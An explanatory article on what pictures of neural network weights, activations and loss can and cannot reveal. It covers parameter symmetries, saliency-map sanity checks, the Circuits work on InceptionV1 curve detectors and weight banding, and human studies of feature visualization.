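# What pictures of neural network weights, activations and training can and cannot show

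## What is being pictured, and how millions of numbers become one image

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, called neurons, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A computer finds these numbers by repeatedly correcting the network's errors on examples, a process called training. The result is stored as long lists of unlabelled decimals, so people draw pictures of networks to understand them. Researchers use the pictures to find out how networks work or why training went wrong, and teachers use them to explain the subject to newcomers.

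A sheet of paper has two dimensions, and colour or animation adds one or two more, while a network can have anything from a handful of adjustable numbers to many billions. Almost every picture therefore leaves out nearly all of its subject, and a pattern in what is left can come from the network or from the way the picture was drawn.

### A network with nine numbers

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice for that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a complete network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons in the middle, A and B, and one output, y:

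A = ReLU(2·x₁ − 1·x₂ − 1)

B = ReLU(−1·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 1)

y = 1·A + 2·B + 0

The nine numbers in these formulas are the network's parameters, though people often call all of them weights, including the biases. They stay fixed while the network is in use. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input. For the input (3, 1), neuron A computes 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, neuron B computes −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0, and the output is 4. For the input (3, 3), the activations are 2 and 1, and the output happens to be 4 again.

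Suppose the right answer for (3, 1) is 3. The loss measures how wrong the network is, usually as the squared error, which here is (4 − 3)² = 1. In practice the loss is an average over many examples, and training lowers it by gradient descent. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter rises. Here the entries are 6, 2 and 2 for the parameters inside A, 8 for the weight on A in the last line, 2 for the final bias, and zero for B's parameters and the weight on B, because B was inactive. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, called the step size, from the parameters. Too large a step overshoots the minimum, and too small a step makes progress slow (Petersen and Zech, 2025, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*). With a step size of 0.01, A's parameters become 1.94, −1.02 and −1.02, its outgoing weight becomes 0.92 and the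 final bias becomes −0.02. The output for (3, 1) is now about 3.46 and the loss about 0.21.

Real training repeats this step many thousands of times, usually on a small random batch of examples each time. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at one moment, so the nine numbers before the step and the nine after it would make two checkpoints.

A network that takes a 28-by-28-pixel image, passes it through 1,000 neurons and has ten outputs already has 795,010 parameters, and it is very small by current standards.

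### Five ways to get an image

The simplest method shows the numbers themselves as brightness, colour or a geometric figure. Fleuret's course slides, *Looking at parameters*, do this for a network with two inputs and 20 ReLU neurons. Each neuron is drawn as a line in the input plane, separating the inputs that activate it from those that do not. (For neuron A above, the line is x₂ = 2x₁ − 1.) From iteration 1 to iteration 9,999, the lines move until together they divide the plane as the task requires. For networks that process images, the weights on a patch of pixels can be shown as a small image. Fleuret considers this reasonable in the first layer but far less so in later ones, whose inputs are no longer pixels. Showing the numbers directly leaves out how they combine with the rest of the network.

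A slice shows the loss instead. One picks a point in parameter space, usually a trained network, and one or two directions, then computes the loss at regular steps along them. One direction gives a curve, and two give a surface. For the network with 795,010 parameters, a surface plot keeps two directions and discards the other 795,008, along with whatever curvature the loss has there. The choice of directions matters a good deal because, as Petersen and Zech point out, random ones will very likely be at right angles to the path that training took, and so miss the most relevant features.

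Projection places many points, such as checkpoints or the activations for different inputs, on a flat map. Each point has one coordinate per parameter or neuron, and a rule such as PCA, t-SNE or UMAP determines its position on the map. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, mentions that Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow the internal states of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. A projection discards some of the distances between points, and which ones it discards depends on the rule.

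A computer can also use gradient descent to adjust the pixels of an input image, keeping the parameters fixed, until a chosen neuron has a very high activation. The resulting synthetic image represents what the neuron responds to, but it leaves out the other inputs that would also activate the neuron, including ordinary photographs.

Finally, one can reduce the whole network to a single number, most often the loss, and plot it against time. A loss curve takes little computation to produce, and nearly everyone who trains a network looks at one. It does not show where in the network a change took place, and two very different networks can have the same loss.

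### One function, many pictures

Even a picture that shows every parameter has a problem, because different parameters can produce the same function. For example, the network above would give the same outputs if we multiplied everything inside neuron A by 10, divided its outgoing weight by 10, and listed B before A.

| | First neuron in the list | Second neuron in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Original | weights 2, −1; bias −1; outgoing weight 1 | weights −1, 1; bias 1; outgoing weight 2 |
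| Rescaled and reordered | weights −1, 1; bias 1; outgoing weight 2 | weights 20, −10; bias −10; outgoing weight 0.1 |

For the input (3, 3), neuron A now computes 20 instead of 2, the outgoing weight of 0.1 brings this back to 2, and the output is still 4. The output also stays the same for every other input, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α, so the outgoing weight can cancel a factor applied before the ReLU. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the function unchanged. The order of the neurons does not matter either, because the next layer only adds up their contributions.

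A picture of the incoming weights looks different in the two cases. If the colour scale runs up to the largest weight, B's weights appear at half strength in the original network and at 5 percent in the rescaled one, where they would be hard to see. Someone comparing the two images might well conclude that B had become unimportant. Slices of the loss also change. Lowering A's outgoing weight by 0.1 reduces A's contribution by a tenth in the original network but removes it completely in the rescaled one, so the same loss looks steeper in that direction. Rescaling does not move Fleuret's lines, because 20x₁ − 10x₂ − 10 = 0 and 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 = 0 describe the same line.

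Many different sets of weights can compute the same function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free scale for every hidden neuron and n! orderings for a layer of n neurons, or about 2.4 billion billion orderings for Fleuret's 20 neurons. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) calls networks that differ only in these ways "observationally equivalent". A stripe or block across neighbouring neurons in a weight image therefore means nothing unless something has fixed the neurons' order.

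Reordering the neurons in a layer leaves the network's output unchanged whenever they share the same activation function, but rescaling their weights by an arbitrary factor fails for S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. With tanh, one can still flip the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) note in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Their survey also covers transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which allow a wider range of changes. A transformer compares the words of a text using two weight matrices, the query matrix and the key matrix. One can mix the columns of the query matrix by any invertible transformation if the key matrix gets the compensating one, because only the product of the two affects the comparison. An image of either matrix alone is therefore weak evidence of how the transformer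 compares words.

Activations pose a difficulty of their own called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which a single number h holds two yes-or-no features as h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because h is then zero and both seem absent. This almost never happens if the features are rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small ReLU networks but left it very unclear how much carries over to real ones, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. A neuron can also respond to several unrelated things without superposition.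 Shi and colleagues show that rotating two perfectly separate features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. Whatever the cause, a caption such as "dog neuron" may describe only part of what the neuron does.

### Three questions to ask of any picture

It helps to ask three questions about a picture before believing it. Does a control picture, made in the same way from something known to lack the structure, look the same? Does the pattern still appear with other plotting choices? Can we use the picture to predict what an intervention on the network will do?

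The best-known use of a control picture concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph on which a network's answer depends most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and replaced its parameters with random numbers. They did this block by block in 17 stages, from the output end to the input, and redrew the maps after each stage. By the last stage, nothing the network had learned was left.

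The plain gradient map, which uses the rate at which the answer changes with each pixel, changed as one would hope when parts of the network were randomized. So did GradCAM, a coarser map that works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation drops negative values as it works back through the network, which gives cleaner and more attractive images, but its map of a junco, a small bird, stayed the same however much of the network was random. The researchers then ran an edge detector, an ordinary image filter that involves no network, and got strikingly similar pictures. A viewer who thought the crisp outline of the bird showed the network's reasoning could have been looking at little more than the edges in the photograph.

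In the same experiment, whether a map seemed to survive depended on a choice about colour that many readers of such a figure would never notice. Two further methods, Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input, give each pixel a positive or negative score. When the researchers plotted only the size of the scores, the bird remained recognizable after several blocks had become random. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

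Later work has weakened the case against Guided Backpropagation, though not the idea of the test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that a typical ImageNet photograph contains one centred object, so the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. They built tasks in which the correct map was known. One task placed two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this test, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one.

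Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found a different flaw in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Two images of pure noise never resemble each other, so noise maps do extremely well on the test, and it therefore cannot rank methods. They also covered parts of images with blurred patches and recorded how the network's output changed. Guided Backpropagation predicted those changes substantially better than the plain gradient. Part of their explanation is that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so a feature the lower layers do not respond to stays irrelevant. That seems right for partial randomization, but it cannot account for the final stage of the 2018 experiment, in which every layer was random and the map still did not change. Yona and Greenfeld's point about the photographs may explain that result.

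Both critiques accept that an explanation of a network should depend on the network, but they change how much one can conclude from comparing a picture with its control. If the two look the same, the picture is no evidence of what the network learned, at least for those images, although the method may still work elsewhere. A difference between them shows only that the picture meets a minimal requirement.

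Analyses of activations can have the same problem as saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained apparently meaningful brain activity from the standard analysis. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, a language model, with entirely random parameters. A simple classifier could still use the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews to tell positive sentences from negative ones with some success. The paper recommends routinely comparing results with those from randomized networks, and suggests partly trained checkpoints as a further control.

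The question about interventions is the most demanding. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. The lowest-level claim is that some information is present in the activations. A claim near the top is that changing the feature changes the network's behaviour by the supposed route, and a claim above that is that the account predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. A picture of a neuron with high activations on photographs of dogs supports a claim near the bottom. Supporting a higher-level claim requires an intervention, such as ablating the neuron (removing or freezing it) and measuring whether the network gets worse at recognizing dogs. Even then, a negative result is hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that ablation sometimes leaves behaviour unchanged because other parts of the network compensate.

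## The weights of image-recognition networks shown as pictures

The first-layer weights of an image-recognition network are the easiest to read as a picture, because their inputs are pixels. Most such networks of the 2010s were convolutional. A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath the filter, and the sums from all positions form a map called a channel. Each layer has many filters and so produces many channels, which are the inputs to the next layer.

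A colour image has three channels of its own: red, green and blue. A first-layer filter therefore has three weights for every pixel it covers, and those three numbers can serve as the colour of one pixel in a picture. A filter 11 pixels wide and 11 high has 363 weights, which fill an 11-by-11 colour image exactly. (Weights can be negative and brightness cannot, so zero usually appears as a middle grey.)

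The picture also shows what the filter responds to. Among all image patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the patch with the same pattern as the weights produces the largest response, so a filter that looks like a slanted edge responds most to an edge with the same slant.

Many first-layer filters are Gabor filters, small patches of blurred stripes that look like edges. Most of the others contrast one colour with another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call it widely accepted that networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in the first layer. However, *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes a convolutional network in which they appear only in the third layer, so a first layer without stripes does not prove that training failed.

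### What Zeiler and Fergus saw in AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition with AlexNet, a convolutional network. Its top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label was not among its five best guesses, was 16.4 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. Nobody had a good account of why it worked so well. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) drew its first-layer filters and found a mixture of very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between.

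The second layer was harder to draw because its inputs are no longer colours. Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvnet, which takes one activation, sets all the others in its layer to zero and runs the network's operations backwards to the pixels. The resulting pictures contained regular artefacts, which they attributed to the first layer's 4-pixel stride, the distance a filter moves between positions. Stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, sampled every 4 pixels, give the same readings as stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. This is called aliasing. At a stride of 2, the 5-pixel stripes no longer give the same readings as coarser ones.

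So they reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The new pictures had more distinct filters and no visible aliasing. On ImageNet's validation images, which were not used in training, top-5 error fell from 18.1 percent for their copy of AlexNet to 16.5 percent for the redesigned network. The redesigned network's first guess was wrong for 38.4 percent of the images, down from 40.5 percent.

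This is a good result for a picture, but Zeiler and Fergus changed more than the filter size and stride. Krizhevsky's team had split AlexNet across two graphics cards and left out some of the connections in layers 3, 4 and 5. Zeiler and Fergus added those connections, and their tables include no network that differs from AlexNet only in filter size and stride. Their results therefore don't show how much of the 1.6-point improvement came from fixing the faults they had seen. Widening layers 3 to 5, a change that no picture had suggested, reduced top-5 error by another half point.

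Some of the artefacts may also have come from the drawing method. A deconvnet lays copies of the 11-pixel filters back onto the image every 4 pixels, so along each row three copies overlap on some pixels and only two on others. This uneven overlap alone can produce a regular pattern. The paper does not include a deconvnet picture of an untrained network, which would have been a useful control.

### Why hidden layers are harder

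A hidden layer, meaning one between the first layer and the output, can receive hundreds of channels instead of three. The weights for each channel can still be drawn as a separate grey patch, as Fleuret does on a slide showing the second layer of a version of AlexNet. That layer connects 64 channels to 192 filters, which makes 12,288 patches. The slide has room for only 300 of them, and a viewer cannot tell what any of the input channels represents.

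In the Circuits project, which began in 2018, researchers at OpenAI tried to explain InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, neuron by neuron. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the project's methods for drawing weights and names three obstacles. A weight between two hidden neurons means little until one knows what both neurons respond to. Important interactions often run between neurons that are not in adjacent layers, so no single stored weight describes them. And there are far too many weights to look at.

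### Three colours for hundreds of channels

The quickest way to draw a filter with many input channels is to reduce the channels to three. Suppose a neuron has a 5-by-5 filter and 200 input channels, which makes 5,000 weights. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) finds a few groups of channels whose weights rise and fall together from one position to the next, and gives each group a strength at each position. Three groups leave 75 numbers to draw, and the three at each position set the amounts of red, green and blue. Each colour represents a group of channels rather than a colour in a photograph, so red might stand for channels that respond to fur.

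Voss and colleagues recommend the method as a quick check that neurons have learned some spatial structure, but acknowledge that it reveals little about what the weights do in the larger network. The method led to the discovery of horizontal stripes in the weights of many neurons in InceptionV1's last convolutional layers. The pattern was so regular that Ludwig Schubert, who found it, thought it was a bug.

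These stripes don't depend on the order of the neurons, because they lie within each filter, where the image fixes the order of the rows. They could still have come from a bug or a numerical problem in training, so Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, built a simplified network that reliably produced the stripes and trained variants of it on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

Turning all the photographs by 90 degrees made the stripes vertical. The pattern therefore depends on the photographs, in which up and down differ more than left and right do.

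Petrov and colleagues link the stripes to global average pooling, a step near the output of many networks that replaces each channel with its average over the whole image. The average reflects how strongly a pattern occurred but not where, so they suggest that the filters just before this step learn to encode vertical position. AlexNet has no such step, and its last convolutional layer has no stripes. When they removed the step from their simplified network, the stripes disappeared.

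Other results fit the explanation less well. Removing the pooling also gave the final layer 49 times as many parameters, and the network overfitted, doing well on its training images at the expense of new ones, so the experiment changed more than the pooling. In another variant, Petrov and colleagues averaged only along each row, which keeps vertical position. The stripes disappeared from the last convolutional layer, as one might expect, but were still clear in the layer before it, which surprised them. They then retrained three standard networks. Rotating the training photographs turned the stripes in all three, while removing the pooling removed the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19. The link to the photographs looks secure. Pooling seems to be a cause in several networks, but stripes can form without it, as they did in VGG19.

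Knowing about the stripes has not led to a better network. Petrov and colleagues could not say whether the stripes are good or bad for a network and had no change to recommend. They also doubted that anyone had yet achieved significant success in using this sort of understanding to design networks, though Zeiler and Fergus had presented this as a main use of their pictures.

### Images as labels for the two ends of a weight

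NMF does not remove the first obstacle, because a viewer still does not know what the groups of channels respond to. The Circuits researchers addressed this by labelling each neuron with its feature visualization, an optimized synthetic image. Such an image does not always represent the neuron's ordinary behaviour, but it is more informative than an index number. Voss and colleagues compare the labels to the variable names a programmer makes up when working out what an unfamiliar program does.

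The weights between one input channel and one neuron form a small grid, which a person can interpret if both the channel and the neuron are labeled. A neuron that responds to cars, for example, has positive weights for windows in the upper part of its filter and for wheels in the lower part. A single synthetic image for all the weights at one position gives a quick overview, but it fails if the position responds to several unrelated things.

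The best-known example is a group of ten neurons in mixed3b, a layer of InceptionV1. They respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation, and receive much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Olah and colleagues drew the 5-by-5 grid of weights between an early detector and a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative, so the later neuron responds most when there is a short piece of curve, running in the right direction, at every point along the arc. For early detectors with the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. The whole arrangement rotates with the orientation of the later neuron.

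### Multiplying layers together

Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights of adjacent layers to deal with interactions that skip a layer. If W₁ leads from layer 1 to layer 2 and W₂ from layer 2 to layer 3, the product W₂W₁ contains one number for each pairing of a neuron in layer 1 with a neuron in layer 3. That number, which they call an expanded weight, is the sum of the contributions of all the paths between the two neurons. The calculation ignores the ReLU in between, so it treats negative sums as if they passed through to layer 3.

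Expanded weights can show a simple pattern that is hard to see in the weights of separate layers. For example, one neuron in mixed3b receives its strongest inputs from five neurons that distinguish black and white from colour, which does not explain much. Its expanded weights one layer further back show that these connections together respond to an absence of colour in the centre of the patch. The method can also skip "bottleneck" layers, which squeeze many channels into a few and whose neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The curve grids described above are expanded weights, each with one ReLU left out.

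Leaving out the ReLU is sometimes a serious mistake. Some neurons in mixed3b respond to the boundaries of objects. One cue for a boundary is fine texture on one side and a smooth surface on the other, as when an object stands before a blurred background. It does not matter which side has the texture. A simplified version needs two intermediate neurons, where l and r are the amounts of fine texture on the left and right:

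P = ReLU(l − r)

Q = ReLU(r − l)

boundary = P + Q

The boundary neuron computes the absolute difference between l and r. If r is 0, raising l from 5 to 6 raises the output from 5 to 6. If r is 8, the same change lowers the output from 3 to 2. The expanded weights don't show this influence of texture, because the expanded weight from l to the boundary neuron is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, and the one from r is also 0.

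Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in a boundary detector of InceptionV1. Neurons two layers back strongly influenced the detectors that feed it, yet the picture of the expanded weights was almost empty. An empty picture of expanded weights is therefore weak evidence that two neurons have no connection. Voss and colleagues suggest computing the influence separately for particular photographs, or looking for the largest influence that any input could produce.

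Pictures of weights expanded across several layers often contain smooth, rounded shapes that resemble drawings of electron orbitals. Voss and colleagues say it is not clear how to interpret these shapes. Running the same calculation on random weights would show whether the shapes depend on training, but their article does not include this comparison.

### Curve detectors written by hand

An explanation of some weights should allow a person to write similar weights without copying them. The Circuits researchers tried this with the curve detectors, after studying at length what those neurons respond to. In *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), they tested the neurons on computer-drawn curves, which raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations.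 The photographs that activated the neuron under study most strongly reliably showed curves.

The cause of weak activations was less clear. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 percent of that neuron's total activation across the dataset. The researchers attributed the rest to noisy images and to subtle curves that Cammarata had missed, and they found some of those curves by tracing the activations back to parts of the photographs. Barely visible changes in a drawn curve could also move the neurons' activations by several standard deviations.

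Olah set the weights of the hand-written version, a small convolutional network with around 50,000 parameters, and Cammarata developed it further. Gabor filters feed into detectors for short line segments, which feed into detectors for longer lines and small curves, and these combine into full curve detectors. Most of the neurons are rotated copies of one another, so a pattern worked out for one orientation could be reused for the rest, and the parameters did not all have to be chosen separately.

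*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares how the hand-written and trained neurons respond to drawn curves. Their responses roughly match over a range of radii and orientations. The hand-written neurons work less well when colours and textures vary, which hardly affects the trained ones.

This is much stronger evidence than a labelled diagram. If the researchers had misread the weights badly, a network built from their account would probably not have detected curves at all. But the result shows only that the method they describe is enough to detect drawn curves. InceptionV1 may also rely on something else, and the difference on colours and textures suggests that the account leaves something out. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights in the curve circuit whose role they did not understand.

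The main finding seems to extend beyond InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also found curve detectors built from line detectors in transformers trained on images, which have a very different architecture.

### Small weights and missing curves

This work covered a small part of one network. The researchers expected to spend a week on the ten curve neurons but spent months. The approach was hard to apply to many neurons deeper in InceptionV1 because they respond to unrelated things. One, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if two neurons each respond to five unrelated things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

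The ten curve neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations, and *Curve Detectors* suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different orientations, help to fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to find features for curves at several of the missing orientations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, each a fixed combination of neurons. One double-curve neuron split mainly into three features, one for each of its two curves and one for both. When Gorton penalized the autoencoder more heavily for using many features at once, the feature for both curves became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. Gorton offers these as examples, not as a systematic survey, but they show that drawing one neuron at a time had missed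 curve detectors in the best-studied layer of the network.

The Circuits researchers generally drew only the largest weights, because each neuron also has too many small ones to inspect one by one. Voss and colleagues said they did not know how much of a network's behaviour depends on these small weights. They hoped that networks with few non-zero weights would make the problem easier, and researchers have since tried this idea in language models.

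One approach is to remove connections and test what the network can still do. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* extracted a sparse circuit for each of a range of categories from AlexNet. Pairs of circuits shared anywhere from less than 1 percent to more than 99 percent of their connections. The study proposes that the full network also needs inhibition to settle competition between these circuits. If so, a connection that seems useless for recognizing a single category may matter when many categories compete.

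Later work on superposition casts doubt on using size to choose which weights to draw. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a tiny network to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and computed the effective weight between each pair of features. Some of these weights lowered the loss. The others, which they call interference weights, did not, and were a by-product of storing more features than dimensions. In a second network trained from a different random start, the useful weights were again clearly positive, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first. In a more realistic version, which stored 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size. The researchers describe these results as very preliminary. If the same holds in large networks, a diagram of the largest weights will include some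 interference weights and omit some useful ones.

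## Synthetic images of what a neuron responds to

The Circuits researchers labeled neurons with synthetic images made by activation maximization. The method works for a neuron in any layer because the result is always an image. Since 2020, several groups have tested whether people who see such images can predict what a neuron will do.

### From noise to a picture

The computer starts from an image of random noise and runs gradient ascent on the pixels, keeping the network's parameters fixed. At each step, it adds a small multiple of the gradient to the pixels to raise the chosen neuron's activation. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which made the method popular, used 2,560 steps for each image.

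Neuron A of the network with nine numbers computes ReLU(2·x₁ − 1·x₂ − 1). Suppose its two inputs are pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. When the neuron is active, brightening the first pixel raises the activation at a rate of 2, and brightening the second lowers it at a rate of 1. The steps therefore push the first pixel up to 1 and the second down to 0, so the feature visualization of A is a white pixel next to a black one. In a deep network, the rates change as the image changes, so different starting noise can lead to different images.

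Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* maximize the average activation of a whole channel rather than the activation of a single neuron. Researchers use "unit" to mean either one. One can also maximize a unit in the last layer, where each unit scores one class, such as "dog". The network then turns these scores into probabilities, but maximizing the probability gives worse images than maximizing the score. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise the probability of "dog" is often to make the other classes unlikely.

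Searching a collection of photographs for those that activate a unit most is simpler than generating an image by optimization. But Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that optimization separates what causes the activation from what merely occurs alongside it. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might be responding to eyes, fur or the lawn behind the dog, and the photographs contain all three.

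A single synthetic image can mislead about what a neuron responds to. When researchers optimized an image for a channel in the middle of InceptionV1, it contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. They then optimized several images at once and rewarded them for differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, so the channel seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs that strongly activated the channel supported this reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

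### Constraints that make the image look natural

In practice the simple procedure produces something close to noise instead of dogs or fur. The image is full of fine repeating patterns that never occur in photographs but activate the unit very strongly. They seem to be related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. *Feature Visualization* traces these patterns partly to strides and pooling, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

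Researchers therefore add constraints. Some penalize fine detail or blur the image at each step, though this also suppresses real edges. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, which favors patterns that the neuron still responds to after these changes. The most realistic images come from a third approach, which searches only among images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate.

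This last approach makes it hard to tell whether a pattern comes from the unit being studied or from the second network. If the second network has learned to draw dogs, it will probably add a nose and ears to anything that resembles a dog, whether or not the unit responds to them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge this problem, but their own milder constraints do not entirely avoid it, because the reward for differences can make unrelated details such as eyes appear.

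*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) measured what is lost by making these images look natural. Its method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its peaks lie). MACO fixes each magnitude at its average across ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases, so the image cannot fill up with fine detail. It also crops the image at random and adds noise at each step.

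When Fel and colleagues removed the cropping and the noise, one network's score for the target class rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs on both of their measures of realism. The image that activates a unit most is therefore different from the one that looks most natural, and whoever makes the images has to choose a compromise between the two. Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image does not necessarily explain the network. If a network relies on something unrelated to the object, an accurate picture of what it relies on may have to look unnatural.

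### Photographs as a baseline

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first experiment on hidden layers to test whether the synthetic images help people. Ten participants saw reference images for a channel of InceptionV1, some that activated it very strongly and some very weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and had to pick the one that activated the channel more. Guessing would be right half the time.

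The participants were right in 82 percent of trials with synthetic reference images and in 92 percent with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more often very confident when they were right. They did little better than chance without any reference images.

A second experiment with 23 participants gave the same ranking. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than lay people, so inexperience alone does not explain why the synthetic images were less helpful. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they were right in 65 percent of trials with a synthetic image and 73 percent with a photograph.

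Photographs may have had an advantage, since participants matched photographs with other photographs in one condition and with an unfamiliar kind of image in the other. But people usually want to know how a network treats ordinary photographs, so the task is reasonable. It is also easy, because Borowski and colleagues picked the new photographs from the extremes of the range to see how well people could do at best.

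### Covering part of a photograph

This experiment did not test the claim that synthetic images separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. A participant who thinks a unit responds to dogs will pick the photograph of a dog, even if the unit responds to fur. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore asked people to predict the effect of an intervention.

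Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. If a unit responds to a dog's eye but not to the rest of the head, for example, someone who knows this should do well. The study had 323 crowd workers, each of whom saw only one kind of reference image.

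| Reference images | Correct answers by crowd workers |
|---|---|
| None | 60 percent |
| Synthetic images | 67 percent |
| Photographs, alone or in other forms | 66 to 67 percent |

The synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. People probably scored 60 percent without any reference images by using common sense, since a square over the main object usually matters more than one over the background.

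The "other forms" included photographs blurred except for the patch that mattered most to the unit. People did no better with these, even though the sharp patch showed them where to look. The limit may therefore come not only from the images but partly from the task or the units, some of which may have no simple description. Still, the result doesn't support the main argument for preferring synthetic images to photographs.

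Fel and colleagues used the same kind of task with 174 participants to compare MACO with the 2017 method on output units of three networks. The 2017 method did not help people significantly more than no images, while MACO did better than the 2017 method. So better constraints can make the images measurably more helpful to viewers, at least for output units, whose meaning the class labels already give.

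### Nine networks and a flaw in the test

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. They found none of the networks easier to interpret than InceptionV1, even those that were newer and more accurate. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did in all nine.

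The comparison could have been unfair to the synthetic images, because other researchers had tuned the method's settings mainly for InceptionV1. To try to avoid this, Zimmermann and colleagues used an automatic procedure to choose the main settings separately for each network. The synthetic images worked better for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, as one would expect if fine-grained noise were part of the problem, but they still worked less well than photographs.

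In a slightly harder version of the task, run on two of the networks, participants judged photographs a little way in from the ends of the range, starting at the 99th percentile, instead of the most extreme ones. Their accuracy fell almost to chance when the reference images were synthetic, and it also fell sharply when they were photographs. Both kinds of reference image come from the extremes of a unit's range, and people apparently learned little from them about how the unit behaves elsewhere.

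*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) identified a flaw in the test. Participants saw weakly activating reference images as well as strongly activating ones, so they could answer by elimination. In one trial, corn appears among the weakly activating images, so a participant can reject a new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to.

To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 of 50,000, which carry little or no information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50 percent, but it was 60.0 percent for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, a transformer.

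The difference between these two baselines can change which network looks easier to understand. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 percent. The ranking reverses when each network is compared with its own baseline, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and the researchers calculate that ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its own.

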